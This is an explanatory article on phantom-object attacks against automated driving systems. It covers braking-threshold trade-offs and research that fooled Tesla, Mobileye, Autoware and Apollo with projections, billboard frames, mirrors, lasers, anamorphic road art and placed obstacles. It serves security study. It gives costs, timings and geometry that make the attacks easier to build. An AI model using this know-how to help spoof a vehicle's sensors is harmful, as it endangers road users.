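# Cautious braking and phantom objects: dividing the tolerance for false alarms and missed detections under attack

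## Why do driving systems brake for objects they are unsure about?

An automated driving system uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate or brake a road vehicle. The usual sensors are cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. None of them can identify everything on the road with certainty. A bush at dusk may look like a child, and the system may miss a child half hidden behind a parked van. The software therefore works with estimates and has to determine whether an estimate is good enough to brake for.

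A driving system produces a false positive when it reports an object that is not there or reacts to one that poses no danger. It produces a false negative, or missed detection, when it fails to report or react to a real object in the vehicle's path. Designers of self-driving vehicles generally accept more false positives in order to have fewer missed detections, because a needless stop usually does far less harm than a collision with a pedestrian. Attackers can exploit that tolerance by creating a phantom object, which the system treats as real although nothing solid is there. Researchers have made a Tesla slow down for a projected image of a pedestrian.

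### From sensor to brakes

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb at night, about thirty metres ahead of a self-driving car. The public documentation for Autoware, an open-source software stack for such vehicles, is detailed enough to trace what happens next. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes version 2.0.0, in which sensor data pass through detectors, a tracker and a prediction step before reaching the planner. The planner is the software that uses the list of detected objects to decide whether to drive on, slow down, steer or stop.

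A detector is typically a neural network that searches each lidar sweep or camera image and outputs boxes. Every box has a class, such as "pedestrian", and a score between 0 and 1. Autoware's default lidar network, CenterPoint, drops any box that scores below 0.35, while BEVDet, a network that works from six cameras, keeps boxes from 0.2 upwards. If the dark coat returns few laser points and the box scores 0.34, CenterPoint discards it and the planner never learns that it existed. At 0.36 the box goes forward. This is the first place where a confidence score becomes a yes or a no. (A cruder detector that only groups neighbouring laser points runs alongside, and may still pick the pedestrian up.)

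The tracker then links boxes from successive moments into tracks and estimates how fast each object is moving. A single box may be noise, so trackers commonly wait for more detections before confirming a new track, which is the second yes-or-no decision. MathWorks' *Joint Probabilistic Data Association Multi Object Tracker* documentation describes a scheme in which a track starts as tentative and becomes confirmed once it has enough detections, after which the tracker treats it as a physical object. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* withholds tentative tracks by default. An older release of Autoware required three measurements before a pedestrian track counted as confident, which takes two or three tenths of a second with a lidar that scans ten times a second. A car at 30 km/h covers about two metres in that time.

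Once the pedestrian is on the planner's list, the remaining questions are mostly geometric. Autoware's stop module puts a stopping point at a set margin before the obstacle and computes how hard the vehicle must brake to reach it. If the answer is too hard, the module cancels its plan, because it does not handle emergencies. A separate module does, and Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* documentation gives its test. For a stationary obstacle in the vehicle's path, the module sends an emergency stop signal when the distance falls below

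$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $t$ its response time, $a$ the assumed deceleration and $m$ a safety margin. With the default values (1 second, 3 m/s² and 2 metres) and a speed of 30 km/h, $d$ comes to about 22 metres. No term in the formula stands for the chance that the obstacle is real.

The braking controller in *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) computes the deceleration needed to stop short of each object in a corridor 2.4 metres wide and up to 80 metres long. It uses the largest value to choose among three actions: keep going, decelerate (from 1.0 m/s²) or brake hard (from 3.5 m/s²). A single false object in the corridor can therefore stop the car, however many other objects the system has identified correctly.

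### Two errors, one threshold

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 34,720 street images from 31 European cities and counted how many of about 195,000 pedestrians each one missed at four score thresholds. The table gives the paper's figures for two pedestrian detectors, CSP and Cascade R-CNN. The last column follows from how a threshold works.

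| Score threshold | Missed by CSP | Missed by Cascade R-CNN | False positives that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6% | 1.2% | all of them |
| 0.25 | 25.1% | 5.6% | those that score 0.25 or more |
| 0.50 | 35.8% | 8.1% | those that score 0.50 or more |
| 0.75 | 52.2% | 10.8% | those that score 0.75 or more |

Neither network changes from row to row; only the score threshold does. Because some real pedestrians score low and some bushes score high, any threshold in the range where their scores overlap will miss some pedestrians and accept some bushes. Raising it rejects more of both. A better detector misses fewer pedestrians for a given number of false alarms, but it still has to trade one error against the other. Cascade R-CNN at its strictest setting misses fewer people than CSP at its loosest.

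A detector set to miss as few pedestrians as possible will also report some that are not there. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained 44 detectors and measured misses only among clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, which they calculated as the emergency braking distance at 30 km/h. For each detector, they found the highest confidence threshold that kept these misses to a minimum, then counted "ghost detections", false boxes with no connection to any pedestrian. Even the best detector averaged 0.48 per image. At ten images a second, that would be nearly five ghost detections a second, though a car need not brake for one on a house front, and the tracker will drop many that do not last. Seven of the detectors missed at least one pedestrian even with the threshold at 0.01.

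Keeping missed detections low causes many more false alarms in bad conditions. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set the threshold of one fixed camera detector separately for each condition, so that it would miss no more than a fifth of the objects on average. The detector then produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image on real images of fog, rain, sand and snow, and between 43 and 117 at night, on a different collection of road images. Keeping the clear-day threshold at night left 28 to 36% of objects undetected.

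A false alarm in a single image is not in itself a driving error, so *Check Your Blind Spots* scores whole braking episodes. It counts a miss if the car never brakes during a stretch when it should, and a false alarm if nothing during a run of braking required it. This scoring is closer to what passengers and other road users experience. It also makes the balance between the two errors depend as much on the tracker's and planner's settings as on the detector's threshold.

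### The expected-cost rule

An object's existence probability, written $p$ here, is the system's estimate of the chance that the object is real. Sources other than the detector can also inform this estimate. In *Extended Existence Probability Using Digital Maps for Object Verification*, Gies, Posselt and colleagues (2020) revise it by comparing tracked objects with elements of a digital map. In their tests, this reduced false positives while keeping the true positives.

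Given $p$, a simple calculation shows when braking is worth it. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of driving on when the object is real, and $C_{\text{brake}}$ the cost of braking when it is not. Driving on then has an expected cost of $p \times C_{\text{miss}}$, and braking has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times C_{\text{brake}}$. Braking is the cheaper choice when

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{brake}}$$

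and solving for $p$ gives the braking threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{brake}}}{C_{\text{brake}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If needless braking carries a penalty of 10 and a miss carries a penalty of 1,000, the car should brake when the probability that an object is real exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. For an object with a 2% chance of being real, the expected penalty is 20 if the car drives on and 9.8 if it brakes, so it should brake, even though there will be nothing there in 98 cases out of 100. At 0.5%, the figures are 5 and 9.95, so it should drive on. Among its faintest detections, a car that follows this rule will brake for phantoms much more often than for people, which is correct behaviour under these penalties.

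The rule is a standard result for decisions in which some errors are worse than others. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) treats such decisions in general form. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the penalties for a miss and a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues express this ratio as λ, the number of false alarms that a user will accept to avoid one miss, and keep a detection when $p$ is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$. A λ of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a λ of 10 gives 9.1%, and a λ of 100 gives the 1% used in the example.

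The result depends on several assumptions, including that braking always prevents the harm. If braking works only with probability $q$, because the object is already too close or the road is wet, the threshold rises to $C_{\text{brake}}/(C_{\text{brake}} + q\,C_{\text{miss}})$. With the same costs and a $q$ of one half, it roughly doubles to 2%. The costs are also averages. Needless braking is a nuisance on an empty street but may cause a crash when a lorry is close behind.

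The rule also needs $p$ to be calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the objects assigned 10% should turn out to be real. Raw detector scores may not be calibrated. Autoware's data format has a field named "existence_probability", but the developers note in the *lidar_centerpoint* documentation that it holds the network's classification confidence, "not probability". The relation between score and probability can also change with the scene. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) derives the same rule in terms of scores and proves that if a detector's scores are systematically high or low for distant objects, no single score threshold is optimal at every distance.

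Taylor and colleagues trained a separate model to convert detector outputs into calibrated probabilities. On new images from the same collection as its training data, the average calibration error was 0.11 percentage points. The model was less accurate on foggy images from another collection, where boxes near the 9.1% cutoff were real 17% of the time. A planner using those probabilities would have ignored some objects that it should have braked for under its own cost ratio. A 1% threshold is even harder to get right, because distinguishing a 1% chance from a 3% chance takes many examples of faint detections.

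Finally, the rule assumes that errors are accidental. The probability $p$ is a frequency in ordinary traffic, where no one has arranged bushes or reflections to cause errors.

### Why fusion leans towards false positives

Most self-driving vehicles combine the reports of several sensors into one list of objects, a step called sensor fusion. Taş and Stiller (2020), in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, observe that fusion can produce errors of both kinds but produces false positives more often, "in order to avoid any severe consequences". This is partly because the rule treats a missed object as worse than a false one, and partly because of the system's layout, as Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) explain in *Driving Through Ghosts*. A typical planner receives the object list but not the raw sensor data, so later steps cannot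 recover a pedestrian missing from the list, though they can still check a false entry. Engineers therefore tune perception to let doubtful objects through, expecting a later step to filter out the false ones.

Autoware's tracker accepts up to twelve streams of detections, and a setting for each stream determines whether that stream alone may start a new track. When one detector loses an object, the others can maintain the track. Letting one stream start a track and others maintain it protects against missed detections, but also gives false detections more ways to start or prolong a track. For detection from cameras alone, Autoware's design calls for a high confidence threshold to limit false positives, but version 2.0.0 does not yet apply one.

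Later stages of the driving system often do not separate real objects from phantoms. According to Taş and Stiller, a conventional planner brakes or swerves for a phantom close to the car whatever its existence probability, then abandons the manoeuvre when the phantom disappears, typically within half a second. They propose a planner that prepares for both possibilities at the same time, that the object is real and that it is not. Some planners reduce the switching by keeping the decision to stop after the obstacle disappears, which makes needless stops longer. One of Autoware's stop planners keeps it for half a second.

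Bühler and colleagues measured the effect in a driving simulator. With perfect information, their test driver, a neural network, averaged 4.2 m/s and had no collisions. They then injected false objects, most of which lasted two or three frames, and let the network treat every object as real. The average speed fell to 3.2 m/s, still without a collision. When they discarded objects below a confidence cut-off, the speed recovered to 4.0 m/s, but 5% of the runs ended in a collision. They attach little statistical weight to the collision figures, so the loss of speed is the firmer result. A car that treats every detected object as real drives slowly and jerkily even without an attack.

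### Who can override a false stop

Some driving systems lean towards braking and others do not, depending mainly on whether there is a human driver. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a rule from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, defines automatic emergency braking (AEB) in ordinary cars as a system that detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver has braked too gently. (Autoware uses the same name for a last-resort module inside a self-driving stack.) AEB is a form of driver assistance, the class of systems that steer or brake while a human stays responsible, whereas a driverless vehicle has nobody on board with that responsibility.

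Designers of automatic emergency braking (AEB), by contrast, tend to favour not braking when the system is unsure. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, explains that braking hard for no reason is dangerous when other traffic follows, and that drivers switch off a system that regularly makes mistakes. A system that only warns may give too many alerts, because the driver remains in control, but one that intervenes is more likely to miss some cases where it should have acted. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) tests how people respond to different levels of caution in cars that drive themselves but still need a human driver.

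The cost rule explains this difference. If an attentive driver would catch nine out of ten of the dangers that AEB misses, the average cost of a miss by the system falls from 1,000 to 100, and the braking threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. Without a driver, the threshold is still 1%. Driverless vehicles therefore have the strongest reason to brake for doubtful objects, but they have nobody at the wheel to end a false stop. In a car with AEB, the driver can override the automatic braking, for instance by turning the steering wheel, according to Transport Canada. That helps only if the driver sees at once that the road is clear, and the first second of phantom braking (braking with no real obstacle ahead) may already be enough to cause a rear-end collision. A driverless vehicle stands still until its software discards the object or a remote operator steps in.

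All of these calculations hold only if errors are accidental, and an attacker causes them deliberately. A $p$ of 1% means that about one in a hundred faint detections of a certain sort was a person, in drives where nobody was trying to fool the car. Someone with a projector decides when a detection occurs, so the recorded frequency doesn't apply to that stretch of road. A well-made phantom may also score 0.9 when the true chance that it is a person is zero, and a stricter threshold would not have helped. The attacker also picks the place, so the relevant harm from needless braking is the harm at the worst available spot rather than the average of 10. Missed detections can be deliberate too, if an attacker hides a real pedestrian from the sensors. When someone chooses the errors, the best threshold depends on how that person will respond to it, which makes the problem a game between two parties.

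## How can an attacker make a car brake for an object that is not there?

An attacker can create a phantom object by sending one of the car's sensors a signal like the one a real object would produce. A picture is enough for a camera, while laser light has to reach a lidar sensor after the right delay.

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiments, which used pictures to test two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). One was Autopilot in the Tesla Model X, which has cameras, a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors. The team tested it on two generations of Tesla's onboard hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3. The other was the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera and display that reads road signs and warns of collisions but cannot brake.

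### Projected pedestrians and a half-second stop sign

On a closed road, the team projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the surface and drove a Tesla with HW 2.5 towards it, with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car's display showed a pedestrian, and the car braked on its own to 14 mph (23 km/h). The Tesla also identified a projected picture of a car as a real one, but for that test the team published only the detection, not whether the Tesla slowed down.

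Press coverage sometimes overstates the pedestrian result. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an October 2020 WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University, says the Tesla stopped for a projected pedestrian, but the team's published speeds show that it slowed by 4 mph. *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, which the university also reposted, from the technology site Ars Technica, is more sceptical, and its author thought the Tesla mostly responded "pretty reasonably" to deliberate attempts to confuse it.

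The Tesla did stop in a later test with HW 3, described in *Demo*, a short 2021 paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues. They inserted a stop sign into one corner of a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube for nine consecutive frames, or 500 milliseconds. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road, as a stand-in for a hacked digital billboard. As the Tesla approached on Autopilot, it detected the sign and stopped in the road.

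Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues say in the headline of their project web page, *Phantom of the ADAS*, that a stop sign shown for 125 ms stopped the Tesla in this test. The 500 ms reported in the demonstration paper is more credible, because the paper describes the set-up and the figure agrees with a separate experiment on display times. The 125 ms figure may be for the Mobileye device, which, according to WIRED, could be fooled by an image lasting an eighth of a second.

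To test display times, the team put a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla and projected videos at 24 frames a second. A stop sign appeared for one frame of each second in the first video, two consecutive frames in the next, and so on up to the full second. The sign started at a different frame each time, so that a chance match with the timing of the car's camera could not decide the result. The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 ms, about ten frames. That is the threshold for reliable detection, and a shorter sign may still work on some attempts. The experiment measured whether the car detected the sign at very close range, not whether it braked.

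A phantom that appears for half a second can get past some of the filters in a driving system. The older Autoware release required three measurements to confirm a pedestrian, which it would have collected in about three tenths of a second. A longer wait (a persistence check) would stop the briefest phantoms, but the car would also react later to real objects. A human driver can easily miss a sign shown for half a second in the corner of an advertisement, and the team wrote an algorithm to place it where people were least likely to notice it.

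### Wrong speed limits on a Mobileye display

*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues) describes tests of what a camera system checks before it accepts a sign. The researchers drove a Renault Captur at about 25 km/h towards a screen and varied one property of the projected sign at a time. The device detected a sign shown for 100 ms but missed signs shown for less time, probably because of the camera's frame rate. It detected signs from roughly 5 to 16 metres away, depending on their size.

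The device rejected speed-limit signs redrawn in seven other shapes, including a triangle and a star, but accepted a round sign in the wrong colours. It also misread several speed limits that no road uses as similar real ones, displaying a projected 71 as 70. The researchers made twenty drives in every hour of the day. Some projections worked in daylight, but results were best in the evening and at night, when there is less ambient light to wash out the image. In a final test on a city street, a projector on a drone cast a sign onto a building, and the device reported a limit of 90 km/h where the real limit was 30.

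Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022), in *bAdvertisement*, did the same with a printed advertisement. They took a lottery advertisement that showed winning numbers in circles, changed a 35 to a 30, and fixed a printed copy to the back of a car in a closed car park. A Mobileye 630 PRO in the car behind read the 30 as a 30 km/h limit. It also read an unaltered number in the advertisement as a 50 km/h limit, so that false reading needed no attacker. In a related test, the device treated a sign projected onto the leaves of a tree as real, although no real sign could be there.

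These false readings show that a second company's product has the weakness found in the Tesla tests. They are not evidence that a car would brake, because they appear on a display and the driver decides what to do about them.

### Was it caution that made the Tesla brake?

Nassi and colleagues suggest on the project page that the Tesla's reaction is "probably the result of a 'better safe than sorry' policy". Under such a policy, the car treats a camera detection as real even if its radar and ultrasonic sensors find nothing there. The researchers inferred this from the car's behaviour, as they had no access to Tesla's software.

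The inference is plausible, but other designs would produce the same behaviour. If the software gave the projected pedestrian a 5% chance of being real, because only the camera had detected it, and braked for anything above 1%, that would be caution in the sense of the expected-cost rule. But the camera's detector may have put the chance at 90%, in which case a car with a threshold of 50% would also have braked. With the stop sign, the software may have had no disagreement between sensors to resolve, because neither radar nor ultrasound can read a sign.

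A higher threshold would have prevented the reaction if the Tesla braked because its threshold was low, but not if its detector was overconfident. The experiments cannot show which explanation is correct because they recorded what the car displayed and did, but not its internal probabilities.

Ben Nassi, the lead researcher, told WIRED that a system would probably have some accidents if it ignored everything the other sensors failed to confirm. This risk exists whichever explanation is right, because a system that requires confirmation from a second sensor will also ignore some real objects.

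### Why there is no simple patch

The project page also argues that phantoms are not bugs in the usual sense. A classic security bug, such as a buffer overflow, is a mistake in the code that lets a program write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. A programmer can fix it by adding a line that checks the size of the data. There is no equivalent line to add to a detector, which is a neural network that learned from labelled pictures of real pedestrians, cars and signs. A projected pedestrian has much the same outline, edges and colours as the pedestrians in those pictures, and the training set contained no projections labelled as fake, so training did not teach the network to tell them apart.

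Fixing this takes new training data or a separate authenticity check, and the team built such a check, called GhostBusters. Both fixes are slower and less certain than correcting a line of code. This account fits the Mobileye's results, which did not depend on a sign's colour or surroundings. A round outline with a number inside was apparently enough for it to identify a speed limit.

In a January 2020 abstract of their first paper on the subject, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) describe how an attacker balances the benefit of an attack against the risk of exposure. Earlier attacks on car sensors required someone to visit the site and install equipment or stickers, which could identify the attacker. Many also required expert skills, knowledge of the targeted model and long preparation. A phantom, they argue, needs only a picture and a way to display it, either from a drone or on a billboard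 connected to the internet. According to the project page, the equipment costs a few hundred dollars. The projectors cost $200 to $300, according to the Ars Technica article, and one had a brightness of just 100 lumens.

The evidence strongly supports the claim that phantoms save an attacker money, but only partly supports the claim that they reduce the risk of being caught. In the Tesla projection test, a person held the projector because local law prohibited drones near roads, though projecting from a drone did work against the Mobileye device. No one in these studies hacked a billboard, and the team cites earlier break-ins by other people as evidence that this is feasible. A phantom is also said to leave no evidence at the scene, but a car that stores its camera footage may have recorded it.

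According to the project page, the researchers kept Tesla and Mobileye updated in a series of emails from early May to October 19. The same sentence appears in Paganini (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, a January 2020 copy of the page, so the emails date from 2019, before the team published the billboard attack. In October 2020 Tesla replied that Autopilot is only for "a fully attentive driver" with hands on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that people do not use it that way.

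### Mirrors and lasers against lidar

Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the self-driving car company Cruise, told WIRED that the billboard attack would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars of the time, because they also used lidar. The Ben-Gurion team did not test such cars. A lidar measures the distance to a screen regardless of the picture on it, so a flat image of a pedestrian does not produce a pedestrian's shape in the lidar data. But attackers can create phantoms in lidar data in other ways.

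A lidar sends out a laser pulse, measures the time $\Delta t$ until light returns and computes the distance

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Light that returns after 100 nanoseconds produces a point 15 metres away. The calculation takes for granted that the pulse travelled in a straight line and that the returning light was the lidar's own. A mirror can bend the path, and an attacker's laser can supply light that the lidar never sent.

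Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirrors. When a pulse hits a mirror, it may bounce to some other surface and return by the same route. The lidar then registers a point at a distance of

$$d_{\text{measured}} = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

where $d_{LM}$ is the distance from lidar to mirror and $d_{MS}$ the distance from the mirror to the other surface. It places that point in the direction in which it sent the pulse. If the mirror is 5 metres away and reflects a wall 4 metres from it, the wall appears 9 metres away, behind the mirror, where the road may be empty.

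The test vehicle was a Kia Soul EV with a roof-mounted lidar, running an older branch of Autoware with CenterPoint as its main object detector. The mirrors were 30-centimetre square tiles that cost about $60 in all. With two tiles, the software reported an "unknown" object with low confidence, which later modules still treated as an obstacle. It reported a car with 65% confidence when there were four tiles and 74% when there were six. CenterPoint's default cut-off in current Autoware is 35%, so the phantom car did not need a lenient threshold to reach the planner.

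Yahia and colleagues then let Autoware drive the car at 8 km/h, with a safety driver on board, along a route that included a turn near the mirrors. Whenever the attack succeeded, the car stopped. With the mirrors in one position, the phantom appeared well ahead, and the car stopped before reaching the turn. With the mirrors in another, it appeared only a few metres away when the car had almost finished turning, and the car braked abruptly. The software worked as designed throughout, since it stopped for what looked like a vehicle in its path. The same cheap equipment could also hide a real object from the lidar, in this case a traffic cone.

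These results are hard to extend to ordinary traffic because the car was moving slowly. According to the model that Yahia and colleagues fitted to their measurements, the largest set of mirrors produced a phantom over about 3 metres of the car's approach. A car covers that distance in about 1.4 seconds at 8 km/h, enough for 13 or 14 lidar sweeps at ten a second, but in 0.2 seconds at 50 km/h, enough for only two. At the higher speed, a tracker that requires three measurements would discard the phantom. Larger mirrors or another layout might give a different result, and the researchers leave higher speeds to future work.

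Their crashes happened in a simulator. A car travelling at just over 25 km/h braked to a standstill in about one second, a deceleration of roughly 7 m/s², and the car behind ran into it. This happened in all three mirror configurations they report. The simulated car used the simulator's standard driving agent instead of Autoware, and a simple rule controlled the car behind. The crashes illustrate how a false stop can cause harm, but not how often it would.

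Laser attacks are older and need more skill. The attacker fires pulses at the lidar, timed so that each arrives when a reflection from the phantom object would. This requires a direct line of sight and precise synchronisation, because a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres. The advantage is that the attacker can choose the phantom's distance.

Yahia and colleagues trace this line of work to a 2015 demonstration by Jonathan Petit and colleagues. A 2019 study by Yulong Cao and colleagues combined a basic indoor test with simulated driving on Baidu's Apollo software, and work in 2024 and 2025 addressed vehicles at cruising speed and at long distance. According to Yahia and colleagues, most earlier lidar studies measured the effect on the raw points or the detector but did not follow it through planning and braking. A false cluster of points is necessary for a false stop,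 but whether the car brakes also depends on the tracker and planner.

### Pictures that stand up from the road

Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, deceived cameras with a picture that lies flat on the road. They used anamorphic art, the technique behind street paintings that look three-dimensional from one spot. To an approaching car's camera, the stretched picture looks like a vehicle standing in the lane. Unlike a projection, it works in full daylight.

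The geometry limits how large the illusion can be. If the camera is at height $H$, and the picture begins at distance $d$ and is to look like an object of height $h$, it must extend along the road for a length of

$$L = \frac{d\,h}{H-h}$$

For a camera 1.4 metres high and 8 metres away, a painting on the road must be 8 metres long to look like an object 0.7 metres tall, and 48 metres long to look like one 1.2 metres tall. A painting on the road cannot look like an object as tall as the camera's height.

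Shuvo and Hossain tested the idea only in simulation, using the same driving simulator as Yahia and colleagues. They designed the pictures to fool one detector and then tried them on four others. Their success rate is the share of camera frames in which the detector confidently reported an object that was not there. Between 3 and 9 metres from the picture, it averaged 71% in sunshine, 63% at night and 56% in rain. It varied by detector from 71% for Faster R-CNN to 27% for RetinaNet. The "over 90%" in the paper's abstract refers to the best conditions.

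According to the paper, the attack "activates" when the car is 6 to 10 metres from the picture, the distance at which detectors begin to report a vehicle. Shuvo and Hossain consider this short distance dangerous because it leaves no time for a gentle manoeuvre and forces the car to brake hard. At 40 mph (64 km/h), a car covers 8 metres in about 0.45 seconds.

The same short distance may also keep the car from stopping completely. A tracker that takes two or three tenths of a second to confirm an object uses up about half of that time, and the brakes need a moment to take effect. The car would soon reach the picture, where the illusion no longer works. Even with an immediate deceleration of 7 m/s², stopping from 40 mph takes about 23 metres. The car would probably brake sharply but briefly, unless the planner holds its decision to stop after the object disappears. The study did not measure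 braking, so this is a calculation.

A second simulation modelled cars that exchange safety messages by radio, on the assumption that a false detection makes a car brake hard and broadcast an emergency message. The extra messages slowed the exchange. With 60 vehicles, the worst-case age of the information rose from 170 to 287 ms.

Shuvo and Hossain compared the internal features that the detector YOLOv5 computed for an ordinary picture of a car and for its anamorphic version, and found a correlation of about 0.97. The network therefore had little basis for distinguishing the two when it classified the object, which may help explain why detectors accept such pictures. This supports the Ben-Gurion team's view that the problem lies in what detectors learn.

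### How the attacks compare

| Attack | Sensor | Equipment | Range in the tests | Duration | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected pedestrian | Camera | Projector, $200–300 | Road surface ahead of the car | Over 416 ms for reliable detection (measured with stop signs) | Whole car (Tesla, HW 2.5) | Slowed from 18 to 14 mph |
| Stop sign in a video advertisement | Camera | 42-inch television | Small campus road | 500 ms | Whole car (Tesla, HW 3) | Stopped |
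| Projected speed limit | Camera | Projector, also on a drone | About 5–16 m | 100 ms | Mobileye 630 PRO in a moving car | Wrong limit on display |
| Altered printed advertisement | Camera | Printed sheet | Following distance in a car park | While in view | Mobileye 630 PRO in a moving car | Wrong limit on display |
| Mirrors | Lidar | Mirror tiles, about $60 | A few metres | While the car is in the right position | Whole research car at 8 km/h | Stopped |
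| Laser pulses | Lidar | Precisely timed laser | Direct line of sight | While the laser is on target | Mostly detectors and raw data | False points or objects |
| Anamorphic road picture | Camera | Print or paint | Begins at 6–10 m | Less than a second at 30 mph or more | Simulation | False detections |

Evidence that a whole vehicle will brake for a phantom comes from two models, the Tesla and the Kia. Both braked on closed sites, at recorded speeds below 30 km/h. These tests show that a phantom can pass through every stage from sensor to brakes, but not how often an attack would work on a busy road or how hard a car would brake from 100 km/h.

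The newest production car in these experiments, the Tesla with HW 3, was current in 2020. The Kia study is from 2025, but it used a research vehicle with open-source software. Manufacturers have had six years since the billboard test to change their detectors and fusion rules, so its display times should not be applied to a car on sale in 2026.

### Attacks outside research

In their January 2020 abstract, Nassi and colleagues wrote that attacks of this kind had "not yet been encountered in the wild". They thought the risk of exposure had deterred attackers and that phantoms would remove that risk. The statement is almost seven years old and predates most of the experiments described here, so it is weak evidence about whether such attacks happen now.

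Similar phantoms have also occurred by accident. In their paper on printed advertisements, Nassi and colleagues describe a Tesla that slowed to a stop for a Burger King sign it had classified as a stop sign, and another that tried to slow down for the moon, which it had taken for a yellow traffic light.

Such accidents would make a real attack hard to recognise. If a stop sign appeared on a billboard for half a second, the driver would probably notice only that the car had braked. "So somebody's car will just react, and they won't understand why," Mirsky told WIRED. The driver's complaint would look like any other report of phantom braking. An investigator would need the camera footage from that half-second to identify the attack.

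## Can a cautious planner be exploited when its sensors are right?

A car can stop needlessly even when its sensors correctly identify everything around it. The planner keeps a safety margin around each object and gives way to road users who might move into the car's path. If the margin is too wide, a real box beside a clear lane can halt the car much as a phantom in the lane would. People have learned that they can hold up a driverless taxi by standing in front of it.

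### Searching a planner for needless stops

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, studied the part of the planner that chooses between actions such as driving on, stopping and changing lane. They use the term semantic denial of service for a weakness that makes the planner so cautious that the car brakes sharply, stays where it is or never reaches its destination, even though the program has not crashed or hung.

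The attacker in the study cannot touch the car's software or interfere with its sensors. The attacker can only place ordinary obstacles near the road, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, a car or a pedestrian, and must obey traffic rules. Dropping a box in the middle of the lane does not count as an attack, because the car should stop for it.

An automated search needs some way to tell a needless stop from a justified one. Wan and colleagues used what they call planning invariants. Each one combines a driving situation, a set of limits on where objects may be, and the action that the planner should keep to as long as the limits hold. On a single-lane road, for example, the limits require that every static object is off the road, that every pedestrian is off the road and not heading for the lane, and that every other vehicle is behind the car or in the oncoming lane. In that case

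$$\text{all objects within the limits} \;\rightarrow\; \text{no stop}$$

and one arrangement of objects that meets the limits but still produces a stop is enough to reveal a flaw. The limits come from common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook, so there is some human judgement in what counts as needless.

The team's tool, PlanFuzz, places objects at random, shifts them until they meet the limits and runs the planner. It then measures how close the code came to a decision to stop, keeps the arrangements that came closest and varies them. PlanFuzz gives the planner the exact position and size of every object, so perception errors cannot cause a stop. PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

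### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested the planners in Apollo 3.0 and Apollo 5.0, two versions of Baidu's open-source driving software, and the planner in Autoware.AI 1.14.0, from an older generation of Autoware. They found nine flaws, seven of them present in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware.

| Planner | Situation | Trigger | Effect | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
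| Apollo | Following a lane | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop | Side buffer too wide |
| Apollo | Changing lane | Car following behind | Gives up the lane change | Follower treated as occupying the new lane |
| Apollo | Passing a stationary vehicle | Second object in front of that vehicle | Permanent stop | Both treated as a traffic queue |
| Apollo | Passing a stationary vehicle | Static object off the road | Permanent stop | Probable coding error |
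| Apollo | Traffic lights | Pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop | Pedestrian treated as crossing |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | Pedestrian leaving the crossing | Emergency stop | Pedestrian treated as approaching |
| Apollo | Stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop | Bicycles treated as waiting traffic |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop | Side buffer too wide |
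| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles in neighbouring lanes | Emergency stop | Side buffer too wide |

The probable coding error is the only one that a simple patch could fix. Wan and colleagues attribute the other eight to parameters or logic that are too conservative. At a stop sign, for example, Apollo lets vehicles that arrived earlier go first, and it counts a bicycle within 5 metres of a lane as waiting. That distance is more than the width of a motorway lane, so a bicycle parked on the pavement can qualify. The rule is sensible for a cyclist about to set off, but a parked bicycle doesn't go, so Apollo keeps waiting for it.

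### A clear lane that counts as blocked

Autoware's planner draws several parallel paths along the road and rejects any path on which a static object would come within 1.2 metres of the car's side. If there are objects on both sides, the gap between them must be at least

$$G = w + 2b$$

where $w$ is the width of the car and $b$ the side buffer. For a car 2 metres wide, $G$ is 2 + 2.4 = 4.4 metres. The narrowest urban lane that Wan and colleagues consider is 2.7 metres wide. With a box just outside each edge of such a lane, the gap is about 1.7 metres too small. Moving the path away from one box only brings it closer to the other, so the planner rejects every path and stops the car in a lane with nothing in it.

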